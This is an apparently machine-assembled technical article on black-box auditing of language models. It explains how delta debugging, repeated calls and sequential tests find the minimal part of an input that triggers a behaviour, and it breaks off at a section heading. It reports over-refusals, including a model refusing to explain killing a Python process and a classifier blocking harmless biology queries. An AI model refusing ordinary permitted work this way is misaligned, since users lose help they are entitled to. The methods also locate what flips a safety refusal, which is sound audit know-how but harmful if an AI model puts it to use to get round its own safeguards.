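# Finding the smallest part of an input that triggers a model's behaviour in black-box audits

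## What a minimal trigger is and why auditors look for one

A language model's answer can depend on anything in its input, which is often long, such as a case file, a folder of code, or a conversation of several hundred messages. When the model misbehaves on a long input, a small part of the text is often responsible. A minimal trigger is a part of the input that causes the same behaviour by itself and contains nothing unnecessary. Auditors look for one by deleting pieces of the input, sending the rest to the model, and checking whether the behaviour still occurs.

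*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) describes a project in which journalists use a language model to search police records from more than 3,500 cases for the names of officers who used force. For one 35-page file, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini returns a single name. If the name is wrong, a newspaper may accuse the wrong officer, so someone has to identify the lines that led the model to it. The journalists often reread the whole file. An engineer's keyword search cut the reading time to about a seventh, but it missed relevant passages and flagged irrelevant ones.

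A wrongful refusal raises the same problem. In *DDOR*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that refuses to explain how to kill a Python process (a running program), and they trace the refusal to the word "kill". A reader could guess that in an eleven-word question, but could not realistically do so in 35 pages of text.

Asking the model which sentences it relied on would take less work than searching for them. Lin and colleagues tried this on five collections of documents, then asked the original question again with only the named sentences as context. The sentences that gpt-4o-mini picked reproduced its answer in 65 percent of cases, those that gpt-4o picked in 74 percent, and those that gemini-2-flash picked in 53 percent. Newer models may do better, but an auditor would still have to run this check, which is already a step of the search.

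### Black-box access and the price of a call

An auditor with black-box access can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the model's weights, internal activations or training data. Most outsiders work this way. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products, and that developers who grant more access do so under individual contracts whose terms are rarely public.

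One request to the model under audit is a *call*. Calls cost money. mkotlikov's *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* gives the list price of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as $10 per million input tokens (word pieces) and $50 per million output tokens, so one call on a file of 100,000 tokens cost a dollar for the input alone. Providers also limit calls. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on the model until 7 July and needed usage credits after that. They had gone nearly three weeks without access before 1 July, because US export controls had led the company to suspend the model for everyone. The system can also change during an audit. In August the company retrained the filter that screens biology questions and cut the number of diverted requests by about 85 percent, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology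 safeguards* (2026). A refusal that an auditor had partly explained in July may therefore no longer have occurred after the change.

How much an auditor can establish from outputs depends on the question. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to audit other models and varied what these auditors could see. Outputs were largely enough to estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups. But auditors that saw only the predictions did no better than chance at catching a developer who answers a query with the model's response to some other input, however many queries they made.

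Black-box access is mostly enough for a trigger search, which only has to find which inputs produce which outputs. But the search can't show which component is responsible. When Fable 5 launched, a separate classifier blocked almost all biology queries, including harmless ones, and passed them to a less capable model. A search on one of these refusals would find a trigger for the classifier rather than for Fable 5. Such refusals can also have a large effect on outside measurements. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18 to 55.56 percent when testers counted refusals as failures.

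The auditor may not see the whole input either. Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, quotes a scientist whose sessions in the coding tool Claude Code kept switching to another model, in one case when he had typed only "hello!". Coding tools send their own instructions along with the user's words, and an auditor cannot delete instructions they do not control. Claburn also reported that one group of safeguards, aimed at work on rival models, could alter the prompt without notice. Anthropic then told Fortune (2026) that it would make those safeguards visible. A trigger found in a black-box audit is therefore a trigger for the whole service as it was on the day of the test.

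### Units, tests and the function f

To search at all, the auditor cuts the input into *units*, pieces to keep or remove whole. A unit can be a word, a sentence, a passage, a message or a document. Let n be the number of units, and let N be the full set of them. For any set S of units, the auditor sends the units in S in their original order and leaves out the others. Then define

f(S) = 1 if the model shows the behaviour on S, and f(S) = 0 if it does not.

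An audit starts with a full input that triggers the behaviour, so f(N) = 1. The empty input normally does not trigger it, so f(∅) = 0. If f(∅) = 1, the behaviour comes from something outside the units, such as the question itself.

Auditors cannot observe f directly, so they use a *judge*, which may be a rule, a person or another model, to decide whether an output shows the behaviour. A *test* is a yes-or-no decision on whether one set of units produces the behaviour. It can take one call or several, because a model may answer the same input differently each time. To keep the definitions simple, we assume that every test on S returns f(S) correctly.

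A *trigger* is a set S of units that is enough to produce the behaviour when the other units are removed, meaning f(S) = 1. The number of units in the trigger is k.

Suppose a context has 16 passages, and the model gives a false answer exactly when passages 3 and 11 are both present. Passage 3 might say which officer signed the incident form, and passage 11 that the signing officer used force. Here n = 16, the set {3, 11} is a trigger with k = 2, and every larger set that contains both passages is also a trigger. Passage 3 has no effect without passage 11. This is an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one unit depends on which other units are present.

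The behaviour in this example is also *monotone*, which means that adding units to a trigger never removes the behaviour. In symbols, if f(S) = 1 and T contains S, then f(T) = 1.

### Being enough and being needed

A *needed unit* is a unit u whose removal from the full input N stops the behaviour, so that f(N \ {u}) = 0. In the example, passages 3 and 11 are both needed, and together they are enough, so the two ideas are easy to confuse.

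The units that are needed and the units that form a trigger can differ when the input repeats information. If passage 5 in the example named the officer outright, the false answer would appear when passage 5 was present or when passages 3 and 11 both were. The auditor could then remove any single passage without changing the answer, so no unit would be needed, although {5} and {3, 11} would both be triggers. Real files often repeat information. Lin and colleagues point out that the same officer may appear in the internal affairs report, the court hearings report and the incident summary.

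For a monotone behaviour, the needed units are exactly those that belong to every trigger. If some trigger leaves out unit u, it is a subset of N \ {u}, so by monotonicity N \ {u} also triggers the behaviour and u is not needed.

If two passages alone make the model give the false answer, an auditor can claim that they are sufficient to trigger it. To claim that a passage is necessary, the auditor has to show that the false answer goes away when the passage is removed. A developer who deletes a trigger shown only to be sufficient may see no change. Zhou and colleagues therefore describe what their search returns as a minimal sufficient trigger, not as the unique root cause of a refusal.

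### Three meanings of "minimal"

A *1-minimal trigger* stops working if any single unit is removed. A *subset-minimal trigger* has no proper subset that is a trigger, so removing any group of units stops the behaviour. A *smallest trigger* has the fewest units of all triggers in the input. Every smallest trigger is subset-minimal, and every subset-minimal trigger is 1-minimal. However, a 1-minimal trigger may not be subset-minimal, and a subset-minimal trigger may not be a smallest trigger.

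When passage 5 is added to the input, {3, 11} is a subset-minimal trigger because neither passage triggers the behaviour alone. It is not the smallest trigger, because passage 5 triggers the behaviour by itself. This happens even though the behaviour is monotone.

Under monotonicity, every 1-minimal trigger is also subset-minimal, as Gupta and Manoj (2022) note in *An Optimal Algorithm for Certifying Monotone Functions*. Suppose T is a 1-minimal trigger and some proper subset A of T is also a trigger. Pick a unit u that is in T but not in A. Then A lies inside T \ {u}, so T \ {u} is a trigger by monotonicity. This contradicts the 1-minimality of T, so no such A exists and T is subset-minimal.

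The argument fails without monotonicity, as an example with three passages shows. Suppose passage A gives a wrong date, 1987, and passages B and C correct it to 1978 and 1979 respectively. Given A alone, the model answers 1987. Given A with either B or C, it follows the correction. Given all three, the corrections conflict and the model falls back on 1987. B and C never produce that date without A. The set {A, B, C} is therefore 1-minimal, because removing any one passage stops the wrong answer, even though {A} is a trigger by itself. An auditor who stops at the 1-minimal set would report B and C unnecessarily.

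Auditors settle for 1-minimality because checking it takes only k tests for a trigger of k units. Confirming that a trigger is subset-minimal takes 2^k − 2 tests when nothing is known about f, as Zeller explains in *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*. That is one test for every subset except the empty set and the trigger itself, whose results the auditor already has. At k = 10, checking 1-minimality takes 10 tests, while checking subset-minimality takes 1,022.

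The literature uses the word "minimal" for different things, which makes results easy to misread.

| Term used here | Zeller | Lin and colleagues | Gupta and Manoj |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-minimal trigger | 1-minimal test case | minimal provenance | minimal certificate |
| subset-minimal trigger | local minimum, or minimal test case | strictly minimal provenance | minimal certificate, when f is monotone |
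| smallest trigger | global minimum | no term | shortest certificate |

Whether language models behave monotonically has to be tested. Lin and colleagues took 1-minimal triggers for answers to questions about documents, added random sentences from the same document 100 times for each trigger, and counted how often the model still gave the same answer. It did so in 88 to 94 percent of cases, depending on the model. The share of questions that are monotone could be lower, because a single enlarged set that fails, even among thousands, is enough to break monotonicity for a question. The figure also comes from question answering and may not hold for refusals.

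### Counting the tests

The obvious way to find the smallest trigger is to test every set of units. Each unit is either in or out, so n units give 2^n sets, or 65,536 for 16 passages. At one call per test and ten seconds per call, the tests would take more than a week.

Removing passages one by one takes 16 tests. The auditor deletes passage 1 and tests the rest. The model still gives the false answer, so passage 1 stays out. The same happens with passage 2. Without passage 3 the false answer disappears, so the auditor puts passage 3 back. The auditor continues in this way through passage 16, and the last test is on {3, 11} alone. The false answer appears in 14 of the 16 tests, all except the two that remove passage 3 or passage 11. These two passages are a 1-minimal trigger, given that the behaviour is monotone. With passages of 500 tokens, the input for all 16 tests would cost about 70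 cents at Fable 5's list price, compared with about $2,600 for testing all 65,536 subsets.

Sixteen is small only because n is small. Lin and colleagues removed sentences one by one from documents averaging 9,000 tokens, which took more than two hours and cost over 100 times as much as asking the original question. Most of the model calls only confirm that a single sentence is irrelevant. A method that can discard many units with one test avoids most of these calls.

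### Origins

In 1943 the economist Robert Dorfman proposed mixing blood samples from several army recruits and testing the mixture for syphilis, so that one negative result would clear the whole group. In *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988), the computer scientist Dana Angluin studied what a learner can find out about an unknown rule by asking questions about it. Gupta and Manoj trace to that work a procedure for finding a 1-minimal trigger of a monotone function with a number of tests proportional to n. In 1999 Andreas Zeller used automated tests to find which of many changes to a program's code had made it fail, and called the method delta debugging. A year later, Hildebrandt and Zeller applied it to program inputs in *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input*, and their 2002 journal paper gave the method its standard form. In their best-known case, a crash in the Mozilla web browser, their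 program cut 95 user actions to 3 and 896 lines of a web page to the single line that caused the crash, in 139 test runs and 35 minutes.

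## Building the test: units, removal, judge and repeated calls

A program can detect a browser crash, which made the Mozilla search easy to automate. A language model's misbehaviour usually needs interpreting, and it may not recur when the auditor sends the same input again. Before searching, the auditor has to decide how to cut up the input, what to put in place of the removed pieces, which outputs count as the behaviour, and how many calls each test needs. If these choices are poor, the tests give wrong values of f(S), and the search can return a wrong trigger without warning.

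### Choosing the units

An auditor can save tests by removing large units first, then splitting those that remain into smaller units to locate the trigger more precisely. Suppose each of the 16 passages in the example has five sentences. Removing the 80 sentences one at a time takes 80 tests. Removing whole passages first takes 16 tests and leaves passages 3 and 11, whose ten sentences take ten more tests, for a total of 26. Starting with four blocks of four passages reduces the total to 22: four tests leave passages 1 to 4 and 9 to 12, eight more leave passages 3 and 11, and ten more test their sentences. The saving depends on the trigger being in few blocks, because if every block held a needed passage, the four block tests would remove nothing.

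Lin and colleagues divide each document into 20 blocks of equal size, look for a set of blocks that reproduces the answer, and only then remove sentences. Zhou and colleagues, whose prompts are much shorter, start with sentences and split the last remaining one into words.

Sentences are a sensible starting unit for most prose, because a program can find where they begin and end and most of them still make sense when the sentences around them are removed. In a conversation, a question and its reply belong together, and in a table the header has to stay with whatever rows remain. The auditor should also decide in advance which parts will never be removed. Lin and colleagues always keep the question and cut only the document, whereas Zhou and colleagues cut the request itself.

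The choice of units limits what the result can show. If passages 3 and 11 came from the same report, and the auditor treated each report as one unit, the search would return the whole report without showing that the two passages interact. A 1-minimal trigger made of passages may also contain many sentences that aren't needed to trigger the behaviour. Zhou and colleagues therefore claim minimality only for the units they chose.

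Some tools label the units inside the input. In *Delta Debugging for LLM-integrated Systems*, Zhu, Mansur and colleagues (2026) wrap each sentence in a pair of tags carrying an identifier computed from the sentence's text. A program can then check whether the model has quoted a sentence exactly. The tags change the input, so an auditor who adds them has to confirm that the model still shows the behaviour.

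### Removing a unit

Most searches simply delete units, which makes the calls cheaper as the input shrinks. Lin and colleagues sort blocks by relevance to decide which to try, but send them in document order because reordering can change the meaning.

Deletion can change the meaning of what is left, however. Suppose a file reads "Officer Reed wrote the report. Officer Hale arrived later. She used a baton." Without the middle sentence, "she" seems to refer to Reed, and the model may now name an officer it never named on the full file. Deletion can also stop a behaviour for uninteresting reasons. If the false answer depends on an abbreviation, deleting the sentence that defines the abbreviation may make the answer disappear. The search will then keep the definition, which is correct but tells the auditor little.

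Word-sized units cause more trouble because deleting them breaks the grammar. For example, deleting "kill" from Zhou and colleagues' refused question, "How do I kill a python process running in the background?", leaves "How do I a python process running in the background?" A model might reply that it can't help because it doesn't understand, and a careless judge could count that reply as a refusal.

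Deletion also shortens the input and moves later text closer to the start. Models do not use every part of a long input equally well, so passage 11 may have more influence as the second of two passages than as the eleventh of 16. Some behaviours depend on length, such as when a model stops following an early instruction in a very long conversation. Any large deletion then stops the behaviour, and the search returns a long trigger whose content is mostly irrelevant.

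The auditor can instead mask each removed unit with a placeholder such as "[passage removed]", which keeps the sequence visible and shows where something is missing. But the model can react to the placeholders. A police file full of them looks redacted, and a model that would have named an officer may become cautious and name nobody. It may also start to refuse, which is a problem if refusal is the behaviour under study.

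Replacing a unit with neutral text of the same length, such as a paragraph about the weather, preserves the input's length and the positions of the other units. This is the best option when the auditor suspects that length matters. However, the inputs don't get shorter as the search proceeds, and text that is neutral for one behaviour may not be neutral for another. Running a few tests with two different fillers will show whether the filler affects the result. A single word can be replaced with a synonym. When Zhou and colleagues changed "kill" to "terminate" in the Python question, the model answered it.

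Zhu and colleagues avoid broken text by leaving the documents whole. They write the beginning of the model's answer themselves, citing only the sentences they want to test, and the model continues it. This requires a service that lets the caller start the reply. A positive result shows that reasoning from those sentences leads to the error. But because the model can still see the rest of the documents, the result does not show that those sentences would produce the error alone, which the definition of a trigger requires.

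Before searching with any method, an auditor needs to test that the full input shows the behaviour and that the input with every unit removed does not. Zhu and colleagues ran both tests when they asked 11 models questions about an invented family, ten times per question. Nine of the models always answered correctly with the full description, and none ever did without it, so the answers had to come from the text. If an auditor's empty input shows the behaviour, removing units will not find the cause. If the full input does not show it, the behaviour is rarer than it first seemed, or the service has changed.

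The control has to use the same kind of removal as the search. An auditor who masks passages should test the input with all 16 masked, because the placeholders alone may cause the behaviour. Both controls are worth repeating from time to time in a long search, since providers can change their filters during an audit.

### Judging the output

A definition such as "the model gives a wrong answer" is too broad for a search. With half of the police file removed, the model may name a different wrong officer or say that the file names nobody. If the judge accepts these outputs too, the search can end with passages that cause a new error unrelated to the original one. "The answer names Officer Reed as the person who used force" is narrow enough to prevent this.

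Delta debugging assumes that a reduced input fails for the same reason as the full one. Zhou and colleagues warn that this may not hold for refusals, because different parts of a prompt can trigger refusals through different mechanisms. A judge that also records the model's stated reason for refusing can catch some of these cases, though models do not always give a reason.

Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, had the same difficulty with simulations of lifts and a small robot, where the same test could fail in different ways on different runs. They group the original test's failures by similarity, target the largest group, and count a reduced test as a success only if its failures belong to that group. An auditor can do something similar by collecting perhaps 20 outputs on the full input, sorting them by kind, and writing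 the definition to fit one kind.

The judge also needs a rule for partial answers. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each under varying settings, and had a judge label every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. On average, 24.9 percent of the requests received different labels on different runs. The share fell to 17.8 percent when Larsen counted partial answers as compliance, and to 11.4 percent when he counted them as refusals. An auditor who leaves partial answers to the judge's discretion will therefore see much instability that a clearer definition would have avoided.

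Some outputs fit neither answer, as when the model asks what the user means, the response breaks off halfway, or the service passes the request to another model. Zeller's delta debugging has a third verdict, *unresolved*, for tests that neither pass nor fail, since a program with pieces missing may not run at all. As with a "no", the search should not discard any units after an unresolved test, but the auditor should record the two verdicts separately. If a third of all tests are unresolved, the units are probably too small or the method of removal is damaging the text. Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, also use the verdict for results that change when they repeat a test.

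When the answer comes from a short fixed list, such as true or false, a program can check whether it exactly matches the original. Free text usually needs a person or a language model as judge. Lin and colleagues measured how well models do this on 2,000 pairs of sentences that people had labelled as equivalent or not. They tried five models with four prompts each and found an average accuracy of about 94 percent. The choice of model mattered more than the wording of the prompt. OpenAI's gpt-4o scored between 96.3 and 96.8 percent and the smaller gpt-5-mini between 90.4 and 91.6 percent, while changing the prompt shifted each model's accuracy by less than two points.

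An error rate of 6 percent is large for a search. If a judge made independent errors at that rate and the auditor used one call per test, a search of 24 tests would contain at least one misjudged test with probability 0.77. The judge's real error rate may be lower or higher, because deciding whether an answer names Officer Reed is easier than deciding whether two arbitrary sentences mean the same thing, and deciding whether a response is subtly manipulative is harder. The auditor can estimate this rate by labelling some of the actual outputs by hand, as Zhou and colleagues did for the small model that detects refusals in their system.

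Judges also disagree with each other, and the same judge can label identical text differently on repeated calls. Larsen had a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku label the same 35,005 responses, and they agreed on 89.1 percent. The most common disagreement was over responses that Llama labelled as refusals and Haiku labelled as partial. One of the tested models, Qwen 2.5, gave five identical responses to each of 154 requests, and Haiku's labels were mixed for 9 of those requests. The tested Llama model gave five identical responses to each of 643 requests, and Haiku's labels were mixed for only 1. Larsen thinks this was partly because Haiku ran at its default setting, which allows some randomness in its output. An auditor can remove this inconsistency by storing the label for each distinct output and reusing it, but the stored label can still be wrong.

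When there is no known correct answer to compare with, Zhu and colleagues run the same input at least ten times, treat the most common answer as correct, and count the others as possible failures. This works for occasional errors, but it would fail in the 16-passage example, where the model gives the false answer nearly every time, so the method would treat that answer as correct.

### The behaviour as a rate

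So far f(S) has been a fixed yes or no. For a model whose answers vary, let p(S) be the probability that one call on the set S produces the behaviour, and choose a threshold τ. Then f(S) = 1 if p(S) is at least τ, and f(S) = 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.5, a set counts as a trigger if it produces the behaviour in at least half of all calls.

Many auditors set the temperature to 0 to avoid this problem, but the outputs still vary in practice. The temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token, and at 0 the model always takes the most probable one. *GYROval* (2026) cites an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different outputs. The outputs differed because of how the server groups requests into batches. With software that makes the computation independent of the batch, all 1,000 outputs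 were identical, but an outside auditor cannot install it on a provider's servers.

Temperature 0 can also change the behaviour. In a true-or-false example that *GYROval* takes from Miller, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raised the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4. If users saw the behaviour at the normal setting, the auditor should search at that setting, even though it takes more calls.

Answers to factual questions vary little at temperature 0. Lin and colleagues took 500 question-text pairs from three collections, ran each 50 times, and measured the share of each pair's outputs that fell in the largest matching group. Depending on the model and the collection, the average share was 93 to 99 percent when the wording had to match exactly, and 97 to 99.8 percent when a judge compared the meaning.

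There is reason to expect less stability elsewhere. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that run-to-run differences in token probabilities were negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. When the answer is written in the document, the model is usually nearly certain of each token, so a small disturbance changes nothing. If the model is close to undecided between answering and refusing, the same disturbance can change which it does. Short answers are also less likely to change because they contain fewer tokens.

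Larsen's results support this only in part. At temperature 0, between 5 and 12 percent of the harmful requests changed label at least once in five runs, depending on the model. But on average, 96.7 to 98.6 percent of a request's runs gave its most common label. That is close to what Lin and colleagues found for facts, although this measure tends to be somewhat higher with five runs than with 50. The instability is concentrated in certain requests. For one model, with temperatures pooled, 89 percent of the copyright requests were unstable, compared with none of the self-harm requests. An auditor studying a borderline refusal should expect instability like that of the copyright requests. All four models were small, and larger ones may be steadier.

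Even if the full input triggers the behaviour consistently, the search may produce doubtful results, because removing pieces can leave a set with p(S) near the threshold. Removing text can also raise the rate. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, Amazon's nova-lite answered 71.7 percent of the questions correctly with the full description and all of them when it saw only the sentences it had cited. Valle and colleagues also found that their reduced tests often reproduced a failure more reliably than the originals. A rate well below 1 on the full input is therefore no reason to abandon a search.

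### How many calls a test needs

The simplest remedy is to repeat each call and take the majority. Suppose a set produces the behaviour in 90 percent of calls. A single call then gives the wrong verdict with probability 0.1. A majority of five is wrong only if the behaviour appears at most twice, and the probability of that is

0.1⁵ + 5 · 0.9 · 0.1⁴ + 10 · 0.9² · 0.1³ ≈ 0.0086.

The same calculation gives 0.0009 for a majority of nine. By symmetry, these figures also apply to a set that produces the behaviour in 10 percent of calls and should receive a "no".

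A search consists of many tests, and a single error can spoil it. By the union bound, the probability of at least one error is no larger than the sum of the error probabilities of the separate tests, even if the errors are not independent. The table applies this bound to a search of 24 tests in which every set has a rate of either 90 or 10 percent.

| Calls per test | Error per test | Calls in total | Bound on the risk of any error |
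|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 24 | none (the sum is 2.4) |
| 3 | 0.028 | 72 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.0086 | 120 | 0.21 |
| 9 | 0.0009 | 216 | 0.02 |

With one call per test and independent errors, the actual risk of an error somewhere in the search would be 0.92 at this level of noise. Five calls per test still leave a risk of about 0.2, which is too high for an accusation against a named officer.

Larger searches need only slightly more repetition per test. *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing via Noisy Binary Search* (Teo and Scarlett, 2021) gives a standard bound for majority votes. If each call is wrong with probability ρ, ln(1/δ)/D calls are enough to reduce a test's error probability to δ, where D = ½ ln(1/(4ρ(1 − ρ))). For ρ = 0.1, D is about 0.51, so a search with ten times as many tests needs only four or five extra calls per test to keep the same overall risk of error. The bound overestimates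 the calls needed when the number is small, giving ten calls for an error of 0.0086 when five are enough.

Repetition helps much less when the rate is close to the threshold. For ρ = 0.4, D falls to about 0.02, and the bound requires 25 times as many calls. If a set shows the behaviour in 60 percent of calls, a majority vote is wrong with probability 0.32 over five calls and 0.27 over nine. Reducing that probability to 0.0086 would take about 140 calls. Calling such a set unresolved is usually more sensible than making that many calls.

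A majority vote is also the wrong rule for a rare behaviour. If the full input produces the behaviour in 20 percent of calls, a majority vote will nearly always reject it. Zhu and colleagues instead count a set as a trigger if it produces the behaviour in more than K of N runs, and the auditor can choose K to suit the rate. Suppose triggers produce the behaviour in 20 percent of calls and other sets in 1 percent. With 40 calls and K = 2, the test misses a trigger with probability 0.008 and accepts a set that is not a trigger with about the same probability. This is roughly as reliable as five calls in the 90 percent case, but takes eight times as many calls.

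Valle and colleagues compare each reduced test with the original instead of using a fixed threshold. By default, they run the reduced test 30 times and apply a statistical test to see whether it fails about as often as the original did. They then check that the failures have similar characteristics to the original ones. Running every candidate 30 times was impractical for long simulations, so their faster version starts with a single run. If that run shows the original failure, the search stores the result and moves on provisionally. If it doesn't, they run the candidate 30 times.

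More calls only reduce random error. If the judge misreads a certain phrase every time, nine calls produce nine copies of the same mistake.

### What a false "yes" does to a search

The union bound treats all errors alike, but their consequences differ. Suppose the auditor tests passages 1 to 8 alone and the test wrongly returns "yes". The search then discards passages 9 to 16, including passage 11. No subset of the remaining passages is a trigger without passage 11, so every correct result from then on will be "no". Even if all later results are correct, a search that assumes the eight passages contain a trigger will be unable to remove any of them and will report all eight as a 1-minimal trigger. If there are more false positives, it will report a smaller set that isn't a trigger either.

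A false "no" does less harm in a search that removes units than in binary search, where each answer, yes or no, rules out part of the input. If the test on passages 3 to 16 wrongly returns "no", the removal search keeps passages 1 and 2 for the time being. It still has a set that triggers the behaviour, and it can try to remove those two passages again later. At worst, the final set is larger than necessary.

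It therefore makes sense to require more evidence for discarding units than for keeping them. The faster method of Valle and colleagues does the opposite at first, accepting a reduction after one successful run, but it archives earlier results so that the search can return to a larger input if a later check fails. An auditor can do the same by saving every accepted set with its outputs. Retesting the current set every few steps limits the work wasted after a false "yes".

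### Stopping early with Wald's test

A fixed number of calls is wasteful when the first few already agree. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, introduced in 1945, updates the evidence after every observation and stops once the evidence is strong enough. The auditor chooses two rates of the behaviour to tell apart, say p = 0.9 for a trigger and p = 0.1 for anything else. The test tracks how many times more probable the results so far would be under 0.9 than under 0.1. This ratio starts at 1. Each call that shows the behaviour multiplies it by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each call that does not divides it by 9.

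The limits depend on the probabilities of a false "yes" (α) and a false "no" (β) that the auditor will accept. The test ends in a "yes" when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α and in a "no" when it falls to β/(1 − α). If α and β are both 0.01, the limits are 99 and 1/99. Two calls in agreement give a ratio of 81, just short of 99, and a third gives 729, so the test stops when one answer leads the other by three.

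For a set with a rate of 90 or 10 percent, this rule errs with probability 0.0014 and takes 3.7 calls on average. A search of 24 tests would therefore need about 90 calls, with a total risk of error of at most 0.03. Using majority votes of nine calls each would lower that bound to 0.02 but take 216 calls. *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (2026) notes that, for choosing between two fixed rates, no test with the same error probabilities as Wald's test takes fewer observations on average.

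The auditor can also set different limits for the two answers, because a false "yes" does more harm than a false "no". If the auditor requires a lead of three to say yes but only two to say no, the probability of a false "yes" stays at 0.0014 and the probability of a false "no" rises to 0.012. Sets that clearly do not trigger the behaviour then take 2.5 calls on average.

The test takes longer on doubtful sets. At a rate of exactly 50 percent, a lead of three takes nine calls on average, and the two verdicts are equally likely. The test can be capped at perhaps 15 calls, and any set that reaches the cap without a verdict is unresolved. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) likewise uses an "inconclusive" verdict when there is too little evidence. In its experiments on whether changes to AI agents had made them worse, Wald's test reduced the number of trials by 78 percent. A trigger search may save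 more or less, depending on how many of its sets are clear cases.

The auditor has to fix the limits before making the calls, rather than checking the results after each call and stopping when they seem convincing. *ConSol* (2025), which uses Wald's test to decide when to stop sampling a model's answers, points out that repeated checks without a correction increase false positives.

Wald's test decides between yes and no but only roughly estimates the rate. To report that the full input produces the behaviour in 70 percent of calls, for example, the auditor needs a different stopping rule. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes precision-based stopping, where sampling continues until the interval around the estimate is narrow enough. This rule suits the first measurement of p(N), on which the threshold depends.

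### Noisy binary search

Wald's test makes each result more reliable, but the search still treats that result as final. Noisy binary search allows for some wrong results and corrects them later. Suppose the auditor is looking for the shortest opening stretch of the file that produces the false answer. In the example this is passages 1 to 11, because passage 3 is already included and passage 11 completes the trigger. The stretch could end at any of the 16 passages, so ordinary binary search finds the end with four correct results.

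If the first test, on passages 1 to 8, wrongly returns "yes", ordinary binary search goes on to test the first four, six and seven passages. These tests correctly return "no", so the search places the end of the stretch at passage 8.

A noisy search starts with the same four tests but keeps a probability for each of the 16 possible end points, beginning at 1/16. If single calls are right 90 percent of the time, the false "yes" raises the combined probability of end points 1 to 8 to 90 percent and leaves 10 percent for end points 9 to 16. Each later "no" makes the later end points more likely. After three of them, end point 8 has 49 percent, and end points 9 to 16 together have 44 percent. The search always chooses the test that divides the probability most evenly, so it now tests the first eight passages again, rechecking the doubtful answer without a special rule for doing so. This time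 the answer is "no", and the probability of end points 9 to 16 rises to 88 percent.

A call that is wrong 10 percent of the time provides about 0.53 bits of information, and picking one of 16 end points takes 4 bits, so a nearly certain result needs at least 7.5 calls on average. The number of calls used by Teo and Scarlett's algorithm approaches this kind of limit for large inputs, but includes additional terms that matter when n is small. Ordinary binary search that repeats each test until one answer leads by three takes about 15 calls for 16 passages.

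A language model's error rate varies between sets, because results are much noisier near the threshold. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, handle this case by assuming only that the behaviour's rate never falls as the stretch gets longer. They look for a point where the rate crosses the threshold to within a chosen margin. In experiments with a margin of 0.1, their method needed fewer samples than plain repetition from about 1,000 positions upwards, and 2.3 times fewer at a billion. They estimate that two earlier methods with good theoretical guarantees would do worse than repetition at any practical size. Careful repetition is therefore a reasonable choice for a file of a few hundred sentences.

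The balance can change when the auditor has a good idea of where to look. *Flake Aware Culprit Finding* applies noisy binary search at Google to find the code change that broke a test, when the test sometimes fails for no reason. The search starts with higher probabilities for the changes that are more likely to be at fault. In a study of more than 13,000 broken tests, it located the faulty changes more accurately than ordinary bisection with repeated runs, whose accuracy levelled off even as the number of runs kept growing. An auditor could likewise start by giving more weight to passages that mention the officer or the use of force. A wrong guess makes the search slower, but later answers can still correct it as long as every passage starts with a probability above zero.

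## Shrinking the input by delta debugging

Removing units one at a time takes one test per unit. Delta debugging tries to discard large blocks first and moves to smaller ones when that fails. Zeller calls the standard algorithm ddmin, and most later methods change one part of it.

### How ddmin works

ddmin always holds a current set of units that triggers the behaviour. The search begins with the full input as the current set and with b = 2, where b is the number of blocks. It then repeats these steps:

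1. Split the current set into b blocks of roughly equal size.
2. Test each block by itself. If one triggers the behaviour, make it the current set, put b back to 2 and return to step 1.
3. Test the current set without each block in turn. If the behaviour survives the removal of a block, drop that block, lower b by one (but not below 2) and return to step 1.
4. If no test gave a "yes" and some block still has more than one unit, double b, or set it to the number of units if that is smaller, and return to step 1.
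5. If every block is a single unit, stop and return the current set.

ddmin tests each block by itself and also tests the input with that block removed. A small block is unlikely to trigger the behaviour by itself, but if it does, the auditor can discard the rest of the input. Removing a small block is more likely to preserve the behaviour, but it shortens the input only a little. After a successful removal, ddmin lowers the number of blocks, b, by only one so that the blocks stay the same size. Going back to two blocks would mean retesting larger block sizes that had already failed.

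The search often reaches the same set in more than one way. With two blocks, for instance, removing one is the same as testing the other alone. The auditor therefore stores each set's verdict and reuses it if the search reaches that set again.

The table shows ddmin's steps on the running example, where the model gives the false answer exactly when passages 3 and 11 are both present. It lists only new sets.

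| Block size | Blocks tested alone | Blocks removed | Passages left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1–8: no; 9–16: no | nothing new to test | 1–16 |
| 4 | four blocks, all no | 1–4: no; 5–8: yes; 9–12: no; 13–16: yes | 1–4, 9–12 |
| 2 | four blocks, all no | 1–2: yes; 9–10: yes | 3, 4, 11, 12 |
| 1 | four passages, all no | 3: no; 4: yes; 11: no; 12: yes | 3, 11 |

The four rows contain 24 tests in total (2, 8, 6 and 8), excluding the first test of the full input. An auditor who stored no results would run 50. Removing the passages one by one takes only 16 tests, but many of ddmin's tests are short, so it sends 104 passages to the model instead of 138. At 500 tokens per passage and Fable 5's list price, the input would cost 52 cents for ddmin and 69 cents for one-by-one removal.

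### What the result guarantees

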